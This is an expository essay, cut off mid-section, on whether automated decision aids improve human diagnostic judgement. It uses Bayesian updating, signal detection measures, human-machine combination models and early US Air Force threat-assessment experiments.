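# Do automated decision-support aids improve or degrade human diagnostic judgement under uncertainty?

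## What a diagnostic judgement is and how a machine can aid it

A diagnostic judgement is an inference from uncertain signs to a state that nobody can observe directly. A doctor judges whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, an air-defence crew whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, and an intelligence analyst whether a neighbouring army is preparing to attack. Engineers have been building machines to help with such judgements since at least the 1960s. Some of these machines only count and sort the signs. Others combine the signs into a probability or name the hidden state, and the person then accepts or overrules the result. Whether the person's final judgement becomes more accurate depends a good deal on which part of the work the machine does, and on how accuracy is defined.

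Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, a report to the US Air Force, worked out an unusually complete example. His experimental subjects played the officer on watch at a fictional warning centre in the basement of the Pentagon, from 3 to 6 PM on a day in April 1975, then still in the future. The centre received reports from a missile-warning radar, a reconnaissance satellite system and the intelligence services. The officer had to weigh six hypotheses. Four were that a particular attack, such as one by China on Japan, would come within 30 days. The fifth covered any other major conflict, and the sixth was that peace would continue.

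Edwards made sure that none of the evidence was conclusive. A radar site might report a yellow status and a dozen low-reliability events in the past 15 minutes. Yellow could mean radio interference or an equipment fault, and the events could be meteors. Elsewhere in the report, Edwards mentions political signs, such as the Russian army cancelling all leave or Moscow calling its diplomats home from the United States "for consultations". Either could precede a war but could also happen without one.

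### Diagnosis and the choice of action

Einhorn and Hogarth (1983), in *A Theory of Diagnostic Inference*, define diagnosis as working out what causal process could have produced a set of observed effects. The reasoning runs backward, from effects to causes, and concerns one specific case. They also call it constructive, because the person may have to come up with a hypothesis that was not on anybody's list. The watch officer has a narrower job, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff fixed the six hypotheses beforehand. Edwards was frank that his proposed machine could work out probabilities for hypotheses but could not invent one. (A present-day language model can suggest new hypotheses, which is a different kind of help.)

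The difference between a diagnosis and a forecast matters little here, although "is about to attack" may sound more like a forecast. In *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, a chapter on intelligence analysis, McClelland (2011) scores detecting a present state and forecasting a future one in the same way, as long as someone eventually learns the truth.

The difference between diagnosing and choosing what to do matters much more. Edwards writes the expected value of an act *j* as

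EV*ⱼ* = Σ*ᵢ* P(H*ᵢ* | D) × w*ᵢⱼ*

where P(H*ᵢ* | D) is the probability of hypothesis *i* given the data, and w*ᵢⱼ* is how good or bad it would be to have taken act *j* if hypothesis *i* is true. Diagnosis supplies the probabilities. The w's come from somewhere else entirely, namely from what is at stake. Suppose the officer puts the chance of an attack at 10%, a needless alert costs 1 unit, an attack that catches everyone unprepared costs 50, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. Staying quiet then has an expected cost of 5 and raising the alert an expected cost of 0.9. The officer should raise the alert while believing that no attack is coming. So a needless alert is not in itself a sign of bad diagnosis, and Edwards insists on grading the two separately.

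### Where a machine can step in

Edwards split decision-making into 13 steps and assigned each to people, machines or both. People would list the possible states and judge how strong each incoming item was as evidence, and the machine would combine their judgements. They would give each judgement as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an item of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another.

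Some invented numbers show how this works. Say an attack is in preparation in 2% of months. That is the base rate, and it amounts to odds of 1 to 49. If an army is five times as likely to cancel all leave before an attack as in peacetime, news of cancelled leave moves the odds to 5 to 49, or about 9%. If a recall of diplomats is ten times as likely before an attack, the odds move again to 50 to 49, roughly even. (The multiplication is valid only if, once we know whether an attack is coming, one sign makes the other neither more nor less likely.)

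Edwards wanted a machine for this step because people do it badly. In an experiment he ran with Lawrence Phillips, subjects saw chips drawn from a bag and judged whether the bag held mostly blue or mostly red chips. Even when the draws justified more than 99.99% certainty, their estimates were around 80 to 90%.

A machine can stop well short of combining the evidence, or go well past it:

| What the machine does | What the watch officer sees | What the officer still has to do |
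|---|---|---|
| Collects | All the reports, in one place | Find the indicators, weigh them, reach a diagnosis |
| Tabulates | "7 of 12 attack indicators present" | Weigh the indicators, reach a diagnosis |
| Aggregates into a probability | "Attack: 30%" | Judge how far to trust the figure |
| Names a diagnosis | "Attack in preparation" | Accept or reject it |
| Recommends an action | "Raise the alert state" | Approve or refuse |

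When a machine only tabulates the evidence, the person still has to weigh it. A machine that aggregates the evidence does this weighing for them, and one that names a diagnosis also sets the threshold for how much evidence is enough.

Many researchers classify such systems with a scheme from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It has four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each stage can have a different level of automation. Collecting reports belongs to the first stage and recommending an alert to the third. Tabulation and aggregation both belong to the second, with aggregation at a higher level, so the stage alone does not distinguish a machine that counts indicators from one that combines them. Naming a diagnosis also belongs to the second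 stage, although the word "hostile" on a radar screen comes close to a recommendation.

Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes what people do instead of simply taking over part of it. An officer who gets a tally may stop reading the reports behind it, so an aided officer's accuracy can't be inferred from the machine's alone and has to be measured. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree with him that models like Parasuraman's may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. It is safest to treat the stages as labels for what a machine does, and to leave open how a person will respond.

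### Keeping score

Suppose an attack is being prepared during 20 of 1,000 watches. An officer raises the alarm on 16 of those 20, a hit rate of 80%, and on 98 of the 980 quiet watches, a false-alarm rate of 10%. The officer is right on 898 of the 1,000 watches, but an officer who never raised the alarm would be right on 980. McClelland advises against using percent correct because it depends heavily on the base rate.

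Now suppose that the officer gets jumpier. Hits go up to 18 of 20 (90%) and false alarms to 196 of 980 (20%). Is this a better diagnostician? Signal detection theory, which grew out of military work on spotting aircraft by radar, has a formula for the ability to tell the two kinds of watch apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the calmer officer, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12, and for the jumpier one it is 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12. Their sensitivity, which d′ measures, is the same, but the jumpier officer demands less evidence before saying yes. A common measure of this threshold, or criterion, is minus half the sum of the two z values, which is +0.22 for the calmer officer and −0.22 for the jumpier one. If sensitivity had improved, we might see 90% hits with false alarms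 still at 10%, for a d′ of 2.56. An aid that merely makes people readier to say "attack" will raise the hit rate, and a researcher who reports only the hit rate will make this look like better judgement.

If the criterion changes while sensitivity stays the same, the pairs of hit and false-alarm rates form a curve called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC). The area under the curve (AUC) is another measure of sensitivity, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Medical papers use "sensitivity" differently, to mean the hit rate, and use "specificity" to mean one minus the false-alarm rate. Calculating d′ requires both numbers.

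McClelland illustrates the two errors with incidents involving American warships. In May 1987 the crew of the USS *Stark* tracked an Iraqi jet but did not judge it hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. Just over a year later the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks the miss probably pushed commanders in the Persian Gulf towards false alarms. That is plausible, but two events are too few to show a shift in criterion.

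Calibration matters once people state probabilities. If the officer says "20%" on 50 watches and an attack is in preparation on about 10 of them, the officer is well calibrated at that level. But an officer can be well calibrated without being able to tell one watch from another, because saying "2%" on every watch matches the base rate.

All these measures need many cases. Edwards shows why with two bags, one holding 70% red chips and the other 70% blue. A coin toss picks the red bag, but by chance five of the first six chips drawn are blue. One person puts the probability of the red bag at 0.45, another at 0.05. The correct calculation gives 0.03. Because the bag was red, the person who said 0.45 was closer to the truth, despite making much worse use of the evidence.

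### Better than what?

An aided person can beat the same person working alone, beat the machine working alone, or beat whichever of those two is better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call the first of these results augmentation. Beating the better of the two they call synergy; another name is complementary performance. They cite an experiment that used the same interface, participant pool and machine accuracy for different tasks, two of which came out like this:

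| Accuracy | Person alone | Machine alone | Together | Change from person alone | Change from machine alone | Change from better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points | −4 points |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +17 points | +9 points |

The aid clearly improved people's judgements of the hotel reviews, but the machine alone was more accurate than people using it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the machine at a task are also bad at telling when to trust it, though the accuracy figures alone cannot confirm this.

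The hotel pattern is typical. Across 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, aided people beat unaided people by an average of 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of the better of the person or machine alone. For tasks with a fixed set of options, like the watch officer's, the shortfall was 0.27. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers and found a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better of the two.

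I would not rely on the exact figures, because results varied enormously between experiments in both analyses. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the newer analysis include a test of the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction for that analysis, with small human checks. It leaves out rule-based aids and simple predictive models, so its results don't apply directly to a machine that tallies indicators.

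The direct way to test whether an aid improves a person's diagnosis is to compare the person using the aid with the person alone. This comparison may also be all that matters where law or ethics requires a human to decide. An organisation that could let the machine decide by itself needs to know how the person and machine together compare with whichever of them performs better alone.

### Too much weight and too little

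A pair can fall short because the person gives the machine's output too much weight, which is automation bias. The officer makes a commission error by raising the alarm when the screen wrongly shows "attack in preparation", despite good evidence to the contrary. Overlooking the cancelled leave because the screen stays blank is an omission error. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, giving the output too little weight.

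A person can accept a machine's wrong answer without relying on the machine more than it deserves. Suppose a machine is right nine times in ten, the officer alone is right six times in ten, and nothing on a given watch suggests that the machine is wrong. An officer who accepts its wrong answer has made an error but shown no bias. To demonstrate automation bias, a researcher has to show that the person had grounds for doubting the machine, or would have done better by relying on it less.

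### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show what an ideal combination of person and machine would achieve, but not whether real people come near it. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes a choice between real operations, large simulations and simplified laboratory tasks for studying people who supervise automated systems. Laboratory tasks let a researcher vary one feature of an aid and know the right answer, but they may leave out what matters most in the field. Simulations with military personnel keep more of the setting and let researchers introduce a malfunction, but they are expensive, and the "right" diagnosis in an invented war may be only the scenario writer's opinion. Medical trials have large numbers of real cases, often with a later test that establishes the correct diagnosis, but they have no adversary trying to deceive the diagnostician.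 Case reports from warning centres and warships show how an aid fails under real pressure, but they cannot give a hit rate, because uneventful days go unreported and investigators already know the outcome.

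## What theory predicts when a person and a machine share a diagnosis

Someone who sees a machine's output before making a diagnosis has to combine at least two uncertain sources, the machine and their own reading of the evidence. The ideal rule for combining uncertain evidence is Bayes's theorem. Edwards writes it in terms of odds, for two hypotheses A and B and an item of data D:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

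The odds after seeing the data equal the likelihood ratio times the odds before. Suppose one in five unidentified aircraft in some area is hostile, which makes the prior odds 1 to 4. A crew radios an aircraft and gets no answer. If 60% of hostile aircraft stay silent and only 10% of harmless ones do, the likelihood ratio is 60/10, or 6, and the odds become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. The absence of a warning sign is also evidence. If the pilot had answered instead of staying silent, the ratio would have been 40/90, or 0.44, and the probability that the aircraft was hostile would have fallen from 20% to 10%.

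Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, with each sign adding or subtracting its own weight. A tally of signs is the same sum with equal weights, so it can rank the evidence wrongly. One sign with a likelihood ratio of 10 is stronger evidence than three independent signs with a ratio of 2 each, which multiply to 8, but the tally is one against three.

Multiplying the ratios for several signs requires the signs to be independent, and Edwards explains when they are not. Cancelled leave and recalled diplomats tend to occur together because both can precede a war, but that kind of correlation does not make the multiplication wrong. His example of a problem is a murder in which the suspect is left-handed and the blow came from behind and to the left. Together these facts are much more incriminating than their separate ratios suggest, since left-handed people find it easier to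 strike from the left. Two items can also be weaker evidence together than their separate ratios suggest, as when two reports repeat one observation. Edwards expected that people would usually have to spot such connections for the machine.

### Why people may combine evidence badly

In the experiments with bags of chips, people changed their minds in the right direction but not far enough. Edwards (1968, republished 2013), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, estimated that people needed two to five observations to shift their opinions as much as one should have. Psychologists called this conservatism and disagreed about its cause.

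Suppose an officer starts with even odds and receives three independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. The correct odds are 64 to 1, a probability of 98%, but the officer says 8 to 1, or 89%. The officer may have misperceived the reports, taking each to have a ratio of 2 and multiplying correctly. Or the officer may have known what each report was worth but combined them badly, which is called misaggregation. Both errors give the same final answer, so to tell them apart a researcher also has to ask the officer about the individual reports.

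Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, reviewed the evidence for both misperception and misaggregation. The evidence for misperception was that people expected random samples to vary more than they do, and that people with more accurate expectations revised their probabilities better. Edwards objected that the experimenters had asked about whole samples, so people had to combine several draws to answer. The evidence for misaggregation came from studies that asked the same people for both likelihood ratios and final odds. Applying Bayes's theorem to people's own ratios gave better answers than the final odds they stated. Because this happened in simulated military intelligence, medical diagnosis and abstract laboratory tasks, Edwards thought misaggregation was probably the major cause.

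Du Charme doubted that either account was enough, because neither explained why people's first revision in a sequence was often close to correct. He conceded that the prior odds in those experiments were even, so people only had to multiply by one to combine them with the first item. He suggested that people process the evidence well but dislike stating extreme numbers. In his experiments, people judged which of two bell-shaped distributions a series of numbers came from. Their odds were close to optimal within 1.0 log odds of the starting point (a factor of ten if he used base-10 logarithms, as Edwards did) and less extreme than optimal beyond that range. When he changed the starting odds, the range moved with them.

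Each account supports a different kind of aid. If people misaggregate, they can judge the individual reports and let a machine multiply the ratios. If they misperceive, the ratios they give the machine will be wrong, and it would do better with ratios from past records. If they only avoid extreme numbers, a machine will improve the stated probabilities, but they may already have known which hypothesis was more likely.

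This last possibility matters for how researchers score an aid. Suppose an officer says 10 to 1 whenever the correct odds are 100 to 1, and about 3 to 1 whenever they are 10 to 1. The officer is badly calibrated but still ranks every watch correctly from least to most threatening. With a suitable threshold, this officer can separate attacks from quiet watches as well as an ideal observer can. A machine that corrected these odds would improve calibration but leave d′ unchanged. Edwards found something rather similar when he tested his own system. The groups largely agreed on which way the evidence pointed and differed mainly in how far their odds moved.

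Sensitivity falls when people misjudge which cases have stronger evidence. Einhorn and Hogarth propose that someone faced with conflicting reports starts from the share that favours a hypothesis and then adjusts it, making smaller adjustments when there are more reports. Their subjects did not know how reliable the reports were, so their judgements could not be compared with a Bayesian answer. Suppose, though, that each report is independent and right 60% of the time, and that the hypotheses start out equally likely. The probability of the favoured hypothesis is then 77% with four reports in favour and one against, and 84% with twelve in favour and eight against. A person who goes by the share in favour will wrongly rank the first case higher, because its share is 80% and the second's is 60%. A display that shows "4 of 5" could well encourage this mistake.

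### Formulas and experts

If people are bad at combining evidence, a formula could do it instead. The psychologist Paul Meehl raised this possibility in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A clinician could form an overall impression from a patient's test scores and history, or a clerk could put the same facts into an equation. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) call the first method clinical and the second mechanical. Across 136 studies, they found that the mechanical method was almost always at least as accurate.

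In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found that mechanical methods had a modest advantage over clinical ones, averaging about 10%, in predicting human health and behaviour. The mechanical method was substantially better in fewer than half of the studies (33% to 47%, depending on the analysis).

Robyn Dawes argued in 1979, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, that a formula often works well even if it gives every cue equal weight, provided that someone has picked relevant cues and knows whether each one makes the outcome more or less likely. When the cues tend to rise and fall together, changing the weights does little to the ranking of cases. A formula also gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, and people often don't. Dawes's argument suggests that a machine that only tabulates may do well, as long as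 no single indicator far outweighs the rest.

The best-known objection comes from Meehl himself. In his example, an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Nobody should still rely on the equation. In Bayesian terms, it left out a fact with an extreme likelihood ratio. Similarly, an air-defence crew's aid might put the odds that an aircraft is hostile at 9 to 1, and an airline might then phone to identify the aircraft as its own. If such a call is 500 times as likely for a harmless aircraft as for a hostile one, the odds drop to 9 to 500, a probability of under 2%.

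People may see a "broken leg", a fact that proves the aid wrong, where there is none. For example, an aid might choose between two possible diagnoses and be right in 80% of ordinary cases. In 1 case in 100, the person knows a fact that proves the aid wrong, and overriding it in those cases raises accuracy by 1 percentage point. But if the person also overrides the aid in another 9 cases in 100, because of facts that only seem decisive, accuracy falls by 5.4 points, since the aid would have been right in 80% of those cases and the person is right in only 20%. A person can therefore be right about every real broken leg and still do worse than the aid.

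Meehl's argument for formulas is strongest when the choice is between the formula and the expert. An expert who sees the formula's answer before deciding might do better or worse than either one alone.

### Two judges

Signal detection theory can treat the person and the aid as two judges. On each watch, each judge produces a number, and a higher number means that the watch looks more like an attack. For each judge, the numbers on quiet watches average 0 and those on attack watches average d′, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. An ideal combination adds the two numbers after giving each a suitable weight. If the judges' sensitivities are d₁ and d₂, the best possible result is

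d′ = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors. It measures how closely their numbers rise and fall together among watches where the truth is the same. It is zero if the judges agree only because both are often right, and positive if they both misread the same blurred image.

If attacks occur on half the watches and neither answer is favoured, a person with a d′ of 1.0 would be right 69% of the time alone, and an aid with a d′ of 1.5 would be right 77% of the time. If their errors are independent, the formula gives a combined d′ of √(1.0² + 1.5²) = 1.80, or about 82% correct. If their errors correlate at 0.5, it gives √(1.75 / 0.75) = 1.53, or 78% correct, which is barely better than the aid alone.

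An aid whose errors correlate with the person's is also harder to use well. The best weights are proportional to d₁ − ρd₂ for the person and d₂ − ρd₁ for the aid. The aid should therefore get one and a half times the person's weight when their errors are independent, but four times as much when the correlation is 0.5. Someone who weights both equally would reach 1.77 in the independent case but only 1.44 in the correlated one, which is worse than the aid alone. Two judges who share many errors also agree more often, so the person may come to trust their agreement more even though it is weaker evidence.

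People may not weight anything, of course. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, set out several simpler ways in which a person might use an aid. For the same person and aid, with independent errors, these work out as follows:

| How the person uses the aid | d′ | Correct, with even base rates |
|---|---|---|
| Weights both judges' evidence by their sensitivity | 1.80 | 82% |
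| Weights both judges' evidence equally | 1.77 | 81% |
| Sees only a yes or no from the aid, and shifts their own threshold by the ideal amount | 1.64 | 79% |
| Says yes if either judge would | 1.56 | 73% |
| Leaves every decision to the better judge | 1.50 | 77% |
| In a disagreement, follows the aid as often as the aid is generally right | 1.38 | 75% |
| In a disagreement, tosses a coin | 1.24 | 73% |

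The rows for a graded aid and a yes-or-no aid show the effect of losing information about the strength of the evidence. When an aid shows only "hostile", the person can't tell whether the evidence was overwhelming or barely enough. The rule of saying yes if either judge would has a higher d′ than the aid alone but a lower percentage correct. It catches 93% of attacks but gives false alarms on 47% of quiet watches, so much of the apparent improvement in hits comes from a looser criterion.

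Tossing a coin still raises this person's d′ from 1.0 when working alone to 1.24. Bartlett and McCarley found that real people came closest to the two least efficient rules.

### Switching to the machine's answer

The same problem looks simpler if the person makes a diagnosis, sees the aid's answer and then decides whether to switch. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the person is initially right 70% of the time, the aid is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they agree, the person keeps the answer. Disagreements come in two kinds:

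- The person is wrong and the aid right in 0.30 × 0.80 = 24% of cases. Let *a* be the proportion of these in which the person switches.
- The person is right and the aid wrong in 0.70 × 0.20 = 14% of cases. Let *b* be the proportion of these in which the person switches.

The person's final accuracy is then

0.70 + 0.24*a* − 0.14*b*

If the person switches in half of all disagreements, regardless of who is right, the result is 0.70 + 0.12 − 0.07 = 75%, which is better than the person alone but worse than the aid alone. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.4, the result is about 84%, which is better than either alone.

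A person cannot beat the aid simply by trusting it more. When *a* and *b* are equal, the formula reduces to 0.70 + 0.10*a*, which never exceeds the aid's 80%. To do better, the person has to switch more readily when the aid is right than when it is wrong. With *a* at 0.8, for example, *b* must be below about 0.66.

People who don't know the answer can use the strength of their own evidence as one clue to when they should follow the aid, because they are more likely to be wrong on cases they find difficult. Someone who makes ideal use of this clue and sees only a yes or no from the aid will reach about 82% under the bell-curve model above, with an *a* of about 0.89 and a *b* of about 0.70. So even the ideal user of this aid, who shows no automation bias, gives up a correct answer in about 70% of the cases where they were right and the aid is wrong.

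If the aid also shows how strong its evidence is, the best possible performance rises to about 84%, and the combination of 0.8 and 0.4 comes close to that. To do better, a person would need to know more about when the aid fails, such as that it has trouble with a certain type of aircraft.

A poor aid can do real damage. If the aid is right only 60% of the time, the final accuracy becomes 0.70 + 0.18*a* − 0.28*b*:

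| Switching | Aid right 80% of the time | Aid right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Never (*a* = 0, *b* = 0) | 70% | 70% |
| Half of all disagreements (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.5) | 75% | 65% |
| More often to right advice (*a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.4) | 84% | 73% |
| Always (*a* = 1, *b* = 1) | 80% | 60% |

The person who switches in half of all disagreements now loses 5 percentage points by having the aid. The more selective person gains 3, but even that is optimistic, because ideal weighting of both judges' evidence would yield only about 72% here. Reaching 73% again requires some extra clue to the aid's mistakes. Even perfect use of an aid this weak improves accuracy only slightly, and by less than careless use can reduce it.

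### When the threat is rare

All these percentages assume that threats and harmless cases are equally common, which they would not be in a warning centre. Suppose a threat is present on 1% of watches, and an aid detects 90% of threats and gives a false alarm on 5% of quiet watches. Its d′ is 2.93, far above that of the judges in the last two sections. Over 10,000 watches, the aid detects 90 of the 100 threats and raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 quiet watches. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are true.

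Bayes's theorem gives the same answer in one step. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18, which raises the odds of a threat from 1:99 to 18:99. If detection stayed at 90%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half of all alarms to be true. When there is no alarm, the chance of a threat drops from 1% to about 0.1%.

*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement on ideal performance with an aid, gives the threshold for responding to such an alarm when a person considers both kinds of error equally bad. The person should say yes only if their own evidence has a likelihood ratio above (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the probability of a threat given the aid's cue. Here *p* is 15%, so the ratio has to exceed 5.5. A person with a d′ of 1.0 will see evidence that strong in only about 11% of the true alarms, so by this standard the ideal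 diagnostician would dismiss nearly nine in ten of the threats that the aid caught.

That would be an absurd way to run a warning centre because it treats the two errors as equally bad. For the watch officer, a surprise attack is 50 times as bad as a needless alert, so raising the alert is worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack is above about 2%.

If a second aid has the same error rates as the first but its errors are independent, alarms from both would raise the probability of a threat to about 77%. The second alarm would not change the probability if both aids depended on the same sensor and made the same errors.

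### Predictions for experiments

Theory doesn't settle whether aids help. It does say what should make the difference, and several of its predictions are open to test.

If people's main problem is misaggregation, they should do better when a machine combines their own judgements of the individual items. If their main problem is reluctance to state extreme numbers, the machine should bring their probabilities closer to the truth without making them much better at telling threats from harmless cases. An experiment can distinguish these explanations only if it measures calibration and sensitivity separately. A machine that only tabulates the evidence should help most when the indicators are about equally informative. It should mislead people when one indicator deserves much more weight than the others, or when they read the tally as a percentage and ignore the number of reports.

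An aid's accuracy should matter, but so should how independent its errors are of the user's. An ideal user with a d′ of 1.0 would reach 1.56 with an aid whose d′ is 1.2 and whose errors are independent of the user's, but 1.53 with an aid whose d′ is 1.5 and whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the user's. A designer who chooses an aid by its solo accuracy could therefore choose the one that helps the user less.

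People's accuracy with an aid should usually fall between their unaided accuracy and the machine's, unless they can recognise its mistakes. An aid more accurate than its user should therefore improve diagnosis but leave the user less accurate than the machine, and a less accurate one should often do harm. To find out why an aid helps or harms, experimenters need to record the person's answer before and after the advice, and report switches to right and wrong advice separately. The theory also assumes that people know roughly how good the aid is. *Leaving money on the table*, an experiment with 127 people, casts doubt on this, because participants fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable.

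Showing people how strong the aid's evidence is should help, but perhaps too little for a small experiment to detect. In the switching example, an experiment would need over 4,000 independent judgements in each condition to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting the difference between 82% and 84%. A null result from a few hundred judgements would be very weak evidence against a benefit of that size.

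People should trust the same aid's alarms less when the base rate of threats is lower. Suppose an aid detects 90% of threats and raises a false alarm in 5% of cases without one. In a laboratory where half the trials contain a threat, 95% of its alarms are true. In a warning centre where threats occur on 1% of watches, only 15% are. People who learn from experience should therefore come to believe the alarm in the laboratory and doubt it in the warning centre, even though the aid is equally sensitive in both.

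## Experiments in which machines tabulated or combined threat indicators

*Diagnostic Judgment as a Function of the Preprocessing of Evidence*, published in *Human Factors* in December 1985, compared two kinds of machine help with none. People used a series of events to estimate how serious a threat was, and each event's position determined how much weight it deserved. In one condition they saw only the raw events, in another a machine tabulated the events, and in a third it also did the computation. The experimenters also varied whether people had to estimate the amount of activity before estimating the threat.

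Estimating activity first helped people most when they had raw events and less when they had a table. It did not help when the machine had already done the computation. Some invented numbers suggest why:

| Position | Weight | Events in the morning | Events in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Middle | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Inner | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Number of events** | | 11 | 9 |
| **Weighted threat** | | 20 | 23 |

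Someone watching the raw events has to count them by position as they arrive, which gets harder as they come faster. They may instead go by a general impression of how busy the period was, which would make the morning seem more threatening than the afternoon. People who first have to say how much activity there was need to keep some kind of count and treat activity and threat as separate questions.

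A table takes care of the counting. If miscounting were the only problem, estimating activity first should have become useless as soon as people had a table. Some benefit remained, perhaps because people with a table can still mistake a busy period for a dangerous one. Once the screen shows 20 and 23, the earlier estimate has nothing left to add. (Another possibility is that estimating first simply made people look harder at the events, which would also matter less as the machine did more of the work.)

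People may have gained nothing from estimating first because the computed figure had already brought them close to the right answer, so the shrinking benefit doesn't mean that computation made their judgements worse. In a task like this the weights define the right answer, so a machine that applies them correctly is never wrong. The experiment therefore tests how much help people need with counting and weighing, but not what they would do with a mistaken threat level.

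### Knowing the weights and applying them

A simpler form of help is to tell people the weights and let them do the sum. Goldsberry (1983), in *In Search of the Components of Task Induced Judgment Decrements*, tried this with job applicants instead of threats. In her first experiment, 24 psychology students rated applicants for a secretarial post from three, four or five skill scores. Half were given the exact weights in the formula that defined the right answer. The other half were told only how the skills ranked in importance. All the students had to do the calculation in their heads.

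The students became less accurate as the number of scores rose, and those with the exact weights did no better than those who knew only the order. The second result is plausible because most of the benefit of the weights comes from getting their order right. For example, if three independent, equally spread scores have weights of 4, 2 and 1, ratings that use weights of 3, 2 and 1 will correlate at 0.99 with the correct ratings, while ratings that use equal weights will correlate at 0.88.

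In a second experiment, Goldsberry described the rule at four levels of precision, but people used only two strategies: weighting the scores equally or weighting them by order of importance. Time pressure made people less accurate and reduced the advantage of weighting by order of importance.

Goldsberry also separated two sources of error. She used each student's ratings to work out the set of weights that the student seemed to be using. Knowledge, *G*, is the correlation between the ratings that those weights would produce and the correct ratings. Control, *R*, is the correlation between the ratings that those weights would produce and the student's actual ratings. When the right answer is a weighted sum, the correlation between actual and correct ratings is

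*r* = *G* × *R*

Someone with a *G* of 0.95 and an *R* of 0.80 will reach 0.76. A machine that applied that person's weights without lapses would reach 0.95 with no extra information. A machine that only tabulates can also improve control, but only by preventing lapses caused by miscounting or forgetting.

Tabulating information can also change how much weight people give each item, because the weights can depend on the layout. Kerkar and Howell (1984), in *The Effect of Information Display Format on Multiple-Cue Judgment*, showed 48 students the intelligence, motivation, skill and experience of job applicants, sometimes as numbers and sometimes as bar graphs. The students gave intelligence the most weight and experience almost none when they saw numbers, but weighted the four more evenly when they saw bar graphs.

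The bars also put all four attributes on scales of the same physical length, which may have made the differences in experience look bigger. Kerkar and Howell ran a second experiment to address this, and concluded from three studies that the format directly affected how much weight people gave each attribute. The tasks had no correct answer, so the studies show that judgement changed but not whether it improved.

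### Showing a commander the computed probabilities

Researchers at Ohio State University built a much more elaborate simulation for the US Air Force. In *An Application of Bayes Theorem as a Hypothesis-Selection Aid* (Southard, Schum and Briggs, 1964), an eight-man team assessed the threat from a hypothetical aggressor, using intelligence from simulated reconnaissance flights over its territory. The team's commander then estimated the probability of each of the aggressor's likely strategies. On half the trials, he could also see probabilities that a computer had calculated with a modified version of Bayes's theorem.

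This experiment directly tested how an aid affects the person's final diagnosis. The commander's estimates were somewhat better with the aid, but the overall effect was not statistically significant. The gain was larger when the team had more data to process.

However, the computer's own estimates were significantly better than the human's, according to the review of the earlier experiment in *The Influence of Experience and Input Information Fidelity upon Posterior Probability Estimation* (Schum, Goldstein and Southard, 1965). So the commander could see more accurate estimates than his own but did not reliably benefit from them.

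The commander of the eight-man team, who made all the final estimates, may have given the computer's estimates too little weight. Or he may have benefited from them, but an experiment with only one person making the final estimates was too small to establish it. The larger gain under heavy load is also ambiguous. He may have relied on the aid more when he was busy, or he may have done worse without it at those times, which would have left more room for improvement.

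Schum and colleagues also give a reason not to overstate the computer's advantage. The experimenters showed participants the probability of each piece of evidence under each hypothesis. The computer could multiply these figures without practice, but there was little assurance that participants had the training or experience to use them well.

Southard, Schum and Briggs (1964) reported a second experiment in *Subject Control Over a Bayesian Hypothesis-Selection Aid in a Complex Information-Processing System*. They varied how much control the commander had over the aid to find out whether more control would make him readier to accept it and improve his diagnoses. The aggressor now had four ways of deploying its forces along a disputed border.

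Giving a commander more control over what goes into the calculation could easily make him more willing to accept the result without making it more useful. He might remove a report that he knows to be false, which would make the computed probabilities more accurate. But he might also keep adjusting the inputs until the result matched what he already thought. He would then readily accept it but learn nothing new from it.

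User satisfaction is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *Development and Application of Decision Aids for Tactical Control of Battlefield Operations* (Levit, Heaton and Alden, 1977), 25 experienced Army officers played the operations officer of a division. The experiment mostly tested planning, with aids for assessing the situation and allocating resources. The aids made the officers more satisfied with the system and better able to work with it. But the performance measures barely changed with what the officers did, so the experiment could not show whether the aids improved their tactical performance.

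### Being confident and being right

In their own two experiments, Schum and colleagues had people estimate how likely each piece of evidence was under each hypothesis, instead of giving the computer ready-made probabilities. The computer combined people's estimates, and the researchers compared its final probabilities with those of people who had done the combining themselves.

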